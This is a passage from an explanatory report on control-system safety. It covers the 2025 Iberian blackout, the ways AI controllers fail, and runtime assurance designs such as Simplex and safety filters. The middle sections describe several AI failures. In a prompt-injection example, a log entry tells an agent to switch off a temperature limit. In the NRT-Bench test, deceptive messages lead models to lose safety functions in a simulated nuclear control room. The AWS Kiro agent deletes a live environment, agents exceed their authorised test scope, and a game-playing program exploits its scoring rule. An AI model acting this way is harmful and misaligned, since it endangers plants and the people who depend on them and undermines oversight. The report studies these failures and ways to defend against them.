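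Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow with studies of organisations that seemed to combine central control with local discretion. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. If the researchers are right, the conflict Perrow saw between central and local control can be resolved in practice.

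However, the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, and a carrier crew can practise its most dangerous task every day, unlike the operators of a national grid, who cannot practise a blackout. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined another apparent success, the American handling of nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls, some of them caused partly by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. But Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because even if a system runs for forty years without an accident, defenders of the claim can say that one is still to come.

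Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks both sides pay too much attention to failures and reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the controls on a system, from valves up to managers and regulators, do not keep it within safe limits, and this can happen even if every component works as specified. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the process, and an action that is correct according to the model can be dangerous when the process is in a different state. With hindsight, an investigator can describe almost any accident as a lack of control, so it is easier to explain accidents with the theory than to predict them. But engineers can use it to list the limits that matter, ask who or what enforces each one, and look for conditions in which a normally safe action would do harm.

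### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, cutting off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the final report of a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, who attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, chiefly weak control of voltage. None of the causes they found involves AI. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* adds that the chair of ENTSO-E's board saw no sign of a cyberattack.

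Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place on a grid. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains it through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both at once. If V is its voltage, I its current, and a and b constants for the line, its net production is roughly:

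Q = a × V² − b × I²

Suppose a power line produces 100 units of reactive power and, at full current, absorbs 150, for a net absorption of 50. Absorption varies with the square of the current, so at half the current the line absorbs only 37.5 units and has a net output of 62.5. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so something nearby has to absorb it.

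Spain had little voltage control where it needed it. Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, supplied about 70 per cent of the country's generation that day. According to Bialek, only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, fewer than normal because of a fire at one plant, and few of them were in the south-west. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, describes warning signs, with voltage instability during the previous week and on the morning of the blackout.

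Half an hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate. From 12:03, power and voltage swung about 0.6 times a second. Investigators traced this to the controls of a wind or solar plant. From 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern familiar to operators. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and its French counterpart followed their agreed procedure. They reduced exports to France, and Red Eléctrica reconnected ten lines and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but the voltage rose because the current was now smaller and spread over more lines, and fewer reactors were connected to lower it.

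At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Bialek give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts. Smaller wind and solar units lose another 208. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, which disconnects 355 megawatts of generation. |
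| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic equipment begins to disconnect customers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open, which keeps the disturbance out of the rest of Europe. |
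| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power, disconnects. The blackout is complete. |

Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines, so its loss raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. Nineteen seconds passed between the first large loss and the second, and about one second between the second and the third. As in the three-line example, each disconnection made the next more likely, although here the lines were carrying too little current rather than too much.

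Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, worked as designed but did not help. It helps when generation is short, but here it disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. This is close to what Leveson describes, an action that suits the expected emergency but does harm in a different one. Bialek notes that the grid would have collapsed even without load shedding.

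The overvoltage was also brief. According to a section of the panel's report, reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal did not count as one.

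### Why nothing stopped it

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents a tree of causes with no single root. Several of them concern equipment that could have absorbed reactive power but did not:

- Renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When output dropped, so did absorption, whatever the voltage was doing.
- Some conventional generators did not meet the requirement to follow their reactive-power targets at least 75 per cent of the time. They faced no financial penalty for this.
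- Operators switched reactors by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The margin for error was also small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, and some plants could disconnect at 435. Others had relays set to trip earlier than the rules permitted, or without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical analysis published before the final report, places the critical overvoltage at substations that collect power from several plants, where the transmission operators could not see it. The operators also could not see most rooftop panels.

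*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators. Many commentators blamed a shortage of inertia for the blackout because solar panels provide none.

The blackout is poor evidence for Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable, because a known remedy had not yet been adopted, even though nobody had foreseen this exact sequence. Power grids do look less simple now than in 1984, when Perrow classed them as tightly coupled but fairly simple. Bialek points out that software in thousands of inverters, the devices that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, increasingly determines how a grid behaves. Engineers do not yet understand how so many inverters act together, he says,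 and he expects more blackouts. But UKERC regards the conditions that day as challenging but manageable. Portugal also relied heavily on renewables, but it required most of them to help control voltage and had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse pulled it down. Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in Spain's rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

### Recommendations and the dispute over blame

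Most of the panel's recommendations, as Power Magazine lists them, would weaken the feedback between voltage and disconnection. Generators should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio, and reactors should switch automatically. Spain should adopt the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere. Grid operators should check the protection settings at power plants and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same flaw contributes to a cascade. Small solar installations should stay connected through brief high voltage. The panel also wants better detection of oscillations and defence plans that react to fast changes in voltage as well as to frequency. All of this is possible with existing technology, but the recommendations are voluntary.

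Spain began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, but responsibility for the blackout is still disputed. The panel assigned no liability. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing. The large power companies blame it. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of their association said Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated warnings and run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional kind that normally controls voltage. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the generating companies.

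Restoring power took until about 4:00 the next morning in Spain and 0:22 in Portugal. In several Spanish regions, attempts to restart from local power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communications failed at some generators and local network companies, which slowed the work and showed how power and telecommunications depend on each other. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years and communications that work for at least 24 hours without outside power. In October 2026, the CNMC warned that Spain had never fully tested its restoration process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

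## What new ways of failing does an AI controller add?

AI played no part in the Iberian blackout, and public records of an AI controller damaging a physical plant are scarce, partly because few plants have used AI to control equipment. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit example in US government reports of generative AI (the kind that produces text or code) in operational technology. Fear of causing errors had also limited the use of older kinds of AI. Much of the evidence on how AI controllers fail therefore comes from cloud software, financial markets and simulators, and only some of it applies to valves and circuit breakers.

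### Unfamiliar conditions and slow drift

A learned controller is a function that engineers fit to examples. It may be very accurate within the range of those examples. Outside that range it still produces output in the usual format, which may not show that it is unreliable. Engineers call the mismatch between training conditions and operating conditions distribution shift.

Suppose a model learned to forecast demand from winters in which the temperature never fell below −5 °C, and each degree of cold added 500 megawatts. Then comes a night of −15 °C. Heat pumps struggle in such cold and electric heaters switch on, so each degree below −5 really adds 900 megawatts. If the model extends the old pattern, its forecast will be too low by:

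10 × (900 − 500) = 4,000 megawatts

That is the output of about four large power stations. Forecasters had a milder version of this problem in spring 2020, when lockdowns cut electricity demand and changed its daily pattern. Models trained on ordinary years predicted too much demand until their owners adjusted them.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a safety standard under which designers should define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Detection is difficult because a combination of measurements can be new even when each one is normal, as on a mild working day when all the factories are closed.

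Drift is slower. Pipes scale up, valves wear and customers change their habits, so the plant gradually stops matching the model. Take a simple controller that measures an error and makes the correction that should remove it. Let A be the effect it assumes one unit of correction has, and R the real effect. Then:

new error = (1 − R ÷ A) × old error

If R equals A, the error disappears in one step. If R has grown to 1.5 times A, the controller overshoots by half the error, but the swings soon die out. At 1.9 times A, each swing is 10 per cent smaller than the last, but at 2.1 times A, each is 10 per cent larger and the plant is unstable. A plant can therefore drift a long way while showing only swings that die out, and then quickly go out of control.

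Conventional controllers also go out of tune as the plant changes, because engineers chose their constants for its earlier condition. But engineers can retune a PID controller by adjusting only three constants, whereas retraining a learned policy may change thousands of numbers at once, and they then have to retest the whole policy.

Frequent updates keep a model current, but they can also spread faults. Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* describes a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Bots change constantly, so every few minutes the company sends a new data file for the model to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put extra entries in the file, which then exceeded a size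 limit and crashed the machines that route traffic. The cause was an ordinary software fault spread by the model's update system, not a bad decision by the model.

### An objective with something missing

Training or optimisation improves whatever score the designers wrote down. If they left something out, the controller may use it up.

Suppose a town draws 50 cubic metres of water an hour from a tower that holds 1,000. Pumping a cubic metre costs 5 cents during six hours at night and 15 cents at other times. The staff have always kept at least 600 cubic metres in the tower in case the pumps fail, but nobody has written this down. The engineers tell an AI to minimise the cost of pumping and give it the only written limit, a minimum of 100 cubic metres.

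| Policy | Lowest level | Pumped at night | Pumped by day | Cost per day | Time to empty if the pumps fail at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's habit | 600 m³ | 700 m³ | 500 m³ | $110 | 12 hours |
| AI with the written limit | 100 m³ | 1,200 m³ | 0 | $60 | 2 hours |
| AI with a limit of 350 m³ | 350 m³ | 950 m³ | 250 m³ | $85 | 7 hours |

The AI cuts the bill by 45 per cent without breaking a rule. If the pumps then fail at the end of the day and the repair takes five hours, the town has no water for three of those hours. Until that happens, the saving appears in the accounts but the lost margin isn't recorded anywhere. The remedy, shown in the last row, is a written requirement that the water in the tower last through a five-hour repair. With that requirement, the AI still saves $25 a day compared with the old habit.

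Learned controllers can find gaps in a scoring rule that its designers did not foresee. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Conventional optimisers also exploit missing limits, but engineers can read the formula to see which limits it contains. With a learned policy, they have to infer the limits from its behaviour. When operators at Yokkaichi phoned a colleague about the AI's strange valve movements, the AI was using a better method, but a controller that was using up a margin could have looked much the same from the control room.

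### False readings and text that acts as an order

A controller gets information about its plant only through its inputs. If a level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, any controller that relies on it may overfill the tank. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program that used fixed rules rather than AI had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

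Learned models add a weakness because an attacker can sometimes find a change to the input that looks trivial to a person but completely alters the model's output. False data may also cause the safety check to miss the error.

Language-model agents can also mistake information for commands, because everything reaches the model as text and it has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. Prompt injection is the deliberate exploitation of this weakness. Suppose an agent reads a log to find out why a pump is hot, and one entry contains an instruction to switch off the temperature limit. A conventional program would store that instruction as data, but an agent might follow it if its owner has connected a tool that can change the limit.

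### Language models in a simulated control room

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often deceptive messages can lead language models to endanger a plant. They built a text-only simulation of a nuclear control room in which the same model filled all five operator roles. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of what the models wrote.

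The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against each of four models. Between 13 and 18 sessions per model (8.7 to 12.1 per cent) ended with the loss of a safety function, which is too small a difference to rank the models. In a larger experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each model, and the rates were 23.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done best in the replay, so a model's results against old attacks may be a poor predictor of its results against new ones.

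At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, and all four failed in none. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap, but chance could explain much of this pattern. If the models failed independently at the measured rates, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions and all four would fail in practically none. The researchers also used a single random seed, so even the same model might produce different failures if the test were repeated.

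The researchers also tested ten added guardrails. With all ten switched on, the share of successful attacks fell from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the guardrails showed no sign of helping Claude Haiku 4.5. An owner who replaces the model should therefore test the guardrails again.

These results do not give the accident rate of a real plant. The simulation does not reproduce reactor physics, the models were small or mid-sized, and no human crew received the same messages for comparison.

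### Agents with too much access

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro's fix was to delete and rebuild the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

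Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It calls the involvement of AI a coincidence and says that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon also says that the event affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases were unaffected. Employees also described a second incident with another AI tool, which Amazon says did not affect a customer-facing service.

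The two accounts are largely compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete. A human engineer could have done the same, but would have had more time to reconsider. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with a simple user error, but peer review also catches human mistakes, so the change is consistent with either account. Amazon's postmortem was internal, so outsiders cannot check whether an engineer working without Kiro would have chosen a less destructive repair.

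Long tasks increase the risk because errors can accumulate from one step to the next, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 100-step task will be free of errors only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Agents often correct their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but a mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo.

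Permissions written into an agent's instructions do not reliably limit what it does either. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded the authorised scope of a test and got into other organisations' systems.

### Many fast controllers at once

Several controllers can fail together even if each would work well alone. Suppose a grid is short of 10 megawatts, and two controllers each detect the shortage and add 10. The grid then has a surplus of 10, so both cut 10, and the shortage returns. With three such controllers, a shortage of 10 becomes a surplus of 20, then a shortage of 40. The arithmetic is the same as for drift, because when three controllers each correct the whole error, their combined effect is three times what each was designed to produce.

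Grid engineers solved this problem for turbine governors long ago by setting each one to supply only a share of the missing power. AI controllers from different suppliers have no such arrangement unless somebody imposes one. Each controller may also have trained in a simulator where the other controllers behaved differently, so a software update to a neighbouring controller can put it in conditions it was not trained for. Identical copies of one model might all take the same action at the same time.

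The best-known case of fast programs reacting to one another is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in US financial markets. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the stock market). The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, until an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

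Economists still dispute how much the fund's order mattered, and US authorities later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders. The programs in the regulators' account followed rules that people had written, and AI had no known part in the crash. A five-second pause worked because a market can stop for that long, but a power grid cannot pause supply and demand while its controllers stabilize.

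### AI-driven patching and the outages of November 2026

AI may also disturb systems it does not control. AI tools have made it much faster to find security flaws in software. Owners then have to install fixes, and a hasty fix can itself cause a failure. In October 2026, AI systems helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. Any interruptions resulting from this advice were deliberate.

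The claim became more prominent in November, when Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed within a short period. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security as saying that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who now works for an investment firm, said that AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws and that, at that scale, some patches cause problems. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption.

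Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. One update can fix many flaws, so the number of risky changes may have grown much less.

The evidence about the individual outages is thin. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI, the failure at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been applying patches for a flaw that researchers discovered with heavy help from AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed hurried patches. JPMorgan itself mentioned only a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the outage to a software release earlier that day, but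 that release may not have been a security patch.

Microsoft's outage does not fit the claim well. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect that overwhelmed servers when reduced capacity, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. The defect came from an earlier fix, but Microsoft had introduced that fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* adds that Microsoft saw no indication that AI agents had caused the disruption. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the air traffic failure began with a bad router installation. Clayton told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated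 the outages were related.

Even where patches caused an outage, leaving the flaws alone might have been worse. *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a think tank that warns against heavy regulation, argues that AI may have prevented more serious failures by finding the flaws first, though nobody can count attacks that did not happen. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. Owners who could identify the most dangerous flaws would need to rush fewer patches.

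### Comparison with older automation

Most of these faults are older than AI. Conventional controllers also act on readings from broken sensors, go out of tune as equipment wears and work against one another. Engineers with too much access have deleted live systems by hand. AI can make the same faults happen faster or spread more widely. An agent may finish a destructive repair before an engineer could have read the proposal, and one faulty update can reach every site within minutes.

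Two of the faults have no close equivalent in a relay or a PID loop. A language-model agent can obey text that was meant only as information, and it can devise an action that nobody listed in advance, so testers cannot check its possible actions one by one. Human operators can also be deceived and can improvise, but the agent acts at machine speed.

In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) studied proposals for AI in microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. In Perrow's terms, they expect AI to make the interactions between components more complex, but think it may loosen the coupling, because a controller that adapts to changing conditions is less rigid than a fixed sequence. However, it can adapt only within the limits of its training data. The study is based on research papers, because the use of AI in microgrids was still mostly experimental.

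AI may also reduce some faults. It does not get tired, it can compare thousands of readings at once, and better forecasts leave dispatchers with fewer surprises. At Yokkaichi, AI took over two valves that conventional automation had failed to manage. But some of these gains need only ordinary automation, which Spain's grid, for example, could use to switch its voltage-lowering reactors.

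## How can an AI controller be held inside safe limits?

Because engineers cannot list in advance everything a learned controller might do, they can use runtime assurance, which checks each action just before it takes effect and replaces it if it is dangerous. The case for safety then depends on the checking mechanism, so nobody needs to understand how the AI reaches its decisions.

The mechanism that holds an AI controller inside safe limits, like any limit on an AI, has to be outside the model. Penalizing violations during training can't replace it. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) consider such penalties as brittle as written instructions, because the penalties make violations rarer but don't rule them out. With an outside check, the model only proposes actions.

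The problem is older than AI. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient in severe pain will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### Simplex: a fallback and a switch

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. It has an advanced controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one runs the plant. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

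Sha explains the principle with the task of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that may contains bugs and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, with a time limit, and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If it runs out of time, or a short check finds the list out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is therefore always sorted correctly, and usually quickly.

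Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the plant would still be stable enough after the command for the fallback to control it, which is easier to determine. The switch rejects any command that might make the plant too unstable for the fallback and lets the rest through, including commands that only waste fuel.

The Boeing 777 follows the same principle, though it uses no AI in this role. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex when the aircraft was designed. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

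### The recoverable region

The switch must happen before the plant reaches a limit. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of Sha's 2001 paper, compares waiting until the limit to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall.

Take a tank whose level must not exceed 10 metres. Its inlet valve closes slowly, so if the level is rising at v metres a minute, the fallback can reduce v by only 0.1 each minute. Call that figure a. Before the level stops rising, it will climb by another v² ÷ 2a, the same formula as for a car's braking distance. The fallback can keep the tank within its limit only if:

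level + v² ÷ 2a ≤ 10

| Rate of rise when the fallback takes over | Further rise | Highest level at which it can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m a minute | 0.05 m | 9.95 m |
| 0.2 m a minute | 0.2 m | 9.8 m |
| 0.4 m a minute | 0.8 m | 9.2 m |
| 0.8 m a minute | 3.2 m | 6.8 m |

The states that satisfy the condition form the recoverable region. A tank at 9.5 metres is inside it if the level is rising at 0.1 metres a minute and outside it at 0.4, but an alarm based only on the level would treat both cases the same. The switch must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks once a minute and the level is rising at 0.4 metres a minute, it must act at 8.8 metres, because the level could reach 9.2 before the next check. It must act even earlier if the AI could open the valve further in that minute.

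Most plants have far more than two quantities to track. Foo describes how Sha handles this. The plant's limits, such as a maximum engine speed, enclose a set of admissible states with flat sides. Inside that set, engineers look for a recoverable region in the shape of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). They use a Lyapunov function, a formula whose value is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control. For two quantities x and y, measured from their set points, it has the form:

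V = px² + qxy + ry²

The engineers choose p, q and r so that the region where V ≤ 1 fits inside the limits. V cannot rise under the fallback's control, so a plant that starts in this region stays there. The switch therefore has to hand control to the fallback before V passes 1. Standard optimisation software can find the largest ellipsoid that fits.

An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the admissible set, so the AI is barred from some states that are within the plant's limits. With two quantities, a circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but with ten, the equivalent ball fills only about 0.25 per cent of its cube. These volumes exaggerate the loss because a plant spends most of its time near its set point, but an optimiser tends to push the plant towards the corners.

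The calculation works for systems that are linear or that engineers can treat as linear in pieces. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to create a trusted fallback and switch for other systems. Chemical plants typically lack a precise model, and Foo says engineers may have to map the recoverable region by experiment.

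Sha's group built a public demonstration that let people send their own software over the web to control an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Users could include bugs on purpose. When control deteriorated, the fallback took over and kept the rod upright.

### Why the fallback should be simple

It may seem safer to build several full controllers and let them vote. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives a model in which this can make matters worse. If C is a program's complexity, E the effort its developers put into it and k a constant, the chance that it works without failure for a time t is:

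R = e^(−kCt ÷ E)

Suppose a team's whole budget would buy one complex controller that fails once in ten years on average. If the team splits the budget among several programs, each one gets less testing and fails more often.

| How the team spends the budget | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% |
| Three complex controllers that vote, a third of the budget each | 83.3% |
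| A complex controller and a fallback a tenth as complex, half of the budget each | 99.6% |

The fallback helps so much because simple software takes little effort to make reliable. But the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently and that the switch always works correctly. Foo reports that Sha acknowledged such assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

Sha also lists three properties engineers have to verify in any such design. First, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the switch. Second, the fallback must run on time, even if the AI is using all the processing power it can get. An AI and a fallback sharing an overloaded server would fail this test. Third, the fallback must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen.

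A power grid has many controllers in many places, so one switch for the whole system is impractical. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component its own switch and a contract that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. A battery site might guarantee never to change its output by more than 5 megawatts a second if the local voltage stays within a stated range. Engineers derive the site's switching rule from its own contract and then check that all the contracts fit together. If a neighbour breaks its contract, the site's guarantee no longer holds.

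### When nobody can verify the fallback

Ordinary Simplex already treats the AI as a black box, but it needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. The black-box version by Mehmood and colleagues removes that requirement. Even the fallback can be a neural network that is sometimes wrong, because a decision module checks the fallback's plans while the system runs.

At each step, the AI proposes one command. The backup controller then generates a sequence of commands that starts with the AI's and brings the system to a condition it can stay in indefinitely. For a self-driving car, the rest of the sequence might be to pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays within its limits throughout, the module stores the sequence and carries out the AI's command. If not, it discards the sequence and carries out the next command from the last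 sequence it stored.

The AI's command therefore takes effect only if a safe sequence of commands can follow it. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is short because the module only ever replaces one safe sequence with another. Their second theorem is about performance. The AI keeps control at every step if a safe sequence can always follow its command, the backup controller always finds that sequence, and the decision module always recognises it as safe.

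Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two came within 175 feet of each other, well below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the decision module set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. In a test with four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The decision module let them come as close as 1,600 feet, so they made smaller detours.

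The drawback is computing time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds unless the work ran in parallel, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. If a check doesn't finish in time, the system follows the stored sequence, so slow computing reduces performance but not safety.

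A power grid would be a harder case, because it has almost no safe state in which the sequence could end. The last step would have to hand the grid to a working controller that engineers trust.

### Safety filters and the tank

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely or not at all. A safety filter changes it as little as possible. One kind uses a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how much room the state x has left. The safe set consists of all states where h(x) is zero or more. Engineers choose a number g between 0 and 1, and the filter allows an action only if:

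h(next) ≥ (1 − g) × h(now)

Each action may use up at most a fraction g of the remaining safety margin. After n steps, at least (1 − g)ⁿ of the original margin is left. This lower bound shrinks but never becomes negative, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

Consider another tank with a limit of 10 metres, but with a fast pump, so that the controller can choose how far the level rises in each step. Here h is 10 minus the level. If the level is 9 metres and g is 0.2:

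h(now) = 10 − 9 = 1

h(next) ≥ 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The next level may be at most 9.2 metres. If the AI commands a rise of 0.5 metres, the filter cuts it to 0.2, while a rise of 0.1 metres would pass unchanged. After the 0.2-metre rise, h must be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the following step, so the level may reach 9.36 metres. If the AI keeps raising the level as much as the filter allows, the level will be about 9.89 metres after ten steps and will never reach 10.

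A higher g lets the AI fill the tank faster but leaves less room for error. If the tank has a metre to spare, the AI may fill it to the brim in one step when g = 1, leaving no margin, but may add only 5 centimetres in the first step when g = 0.05.

The guarantee also assumes that the level rises by exactly the amount the filter calculates. Suppose rain or a leaking valve can add up to 0.05 metres in any step. The filter must then subtract this from what it allows:

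largest permitted rise = g × h − 0.05

At 9 metres, the AI may now raise the level by 0.15 metres instead of 0.2. At 9.75 metres, g × h is also 0.05, so it may not raise the level at all. The AI can no longer fill the top 25 centimetres of the tank. A smaller g would make this strip wider.

With the slow valve of the earlier tank, h = 10 − level would be the wrong function. At 9.5 metres it would show half a metre of room, even if the level were rising too fast for the valve to stop it in time. A suitable h would subtract the braking distance as well:

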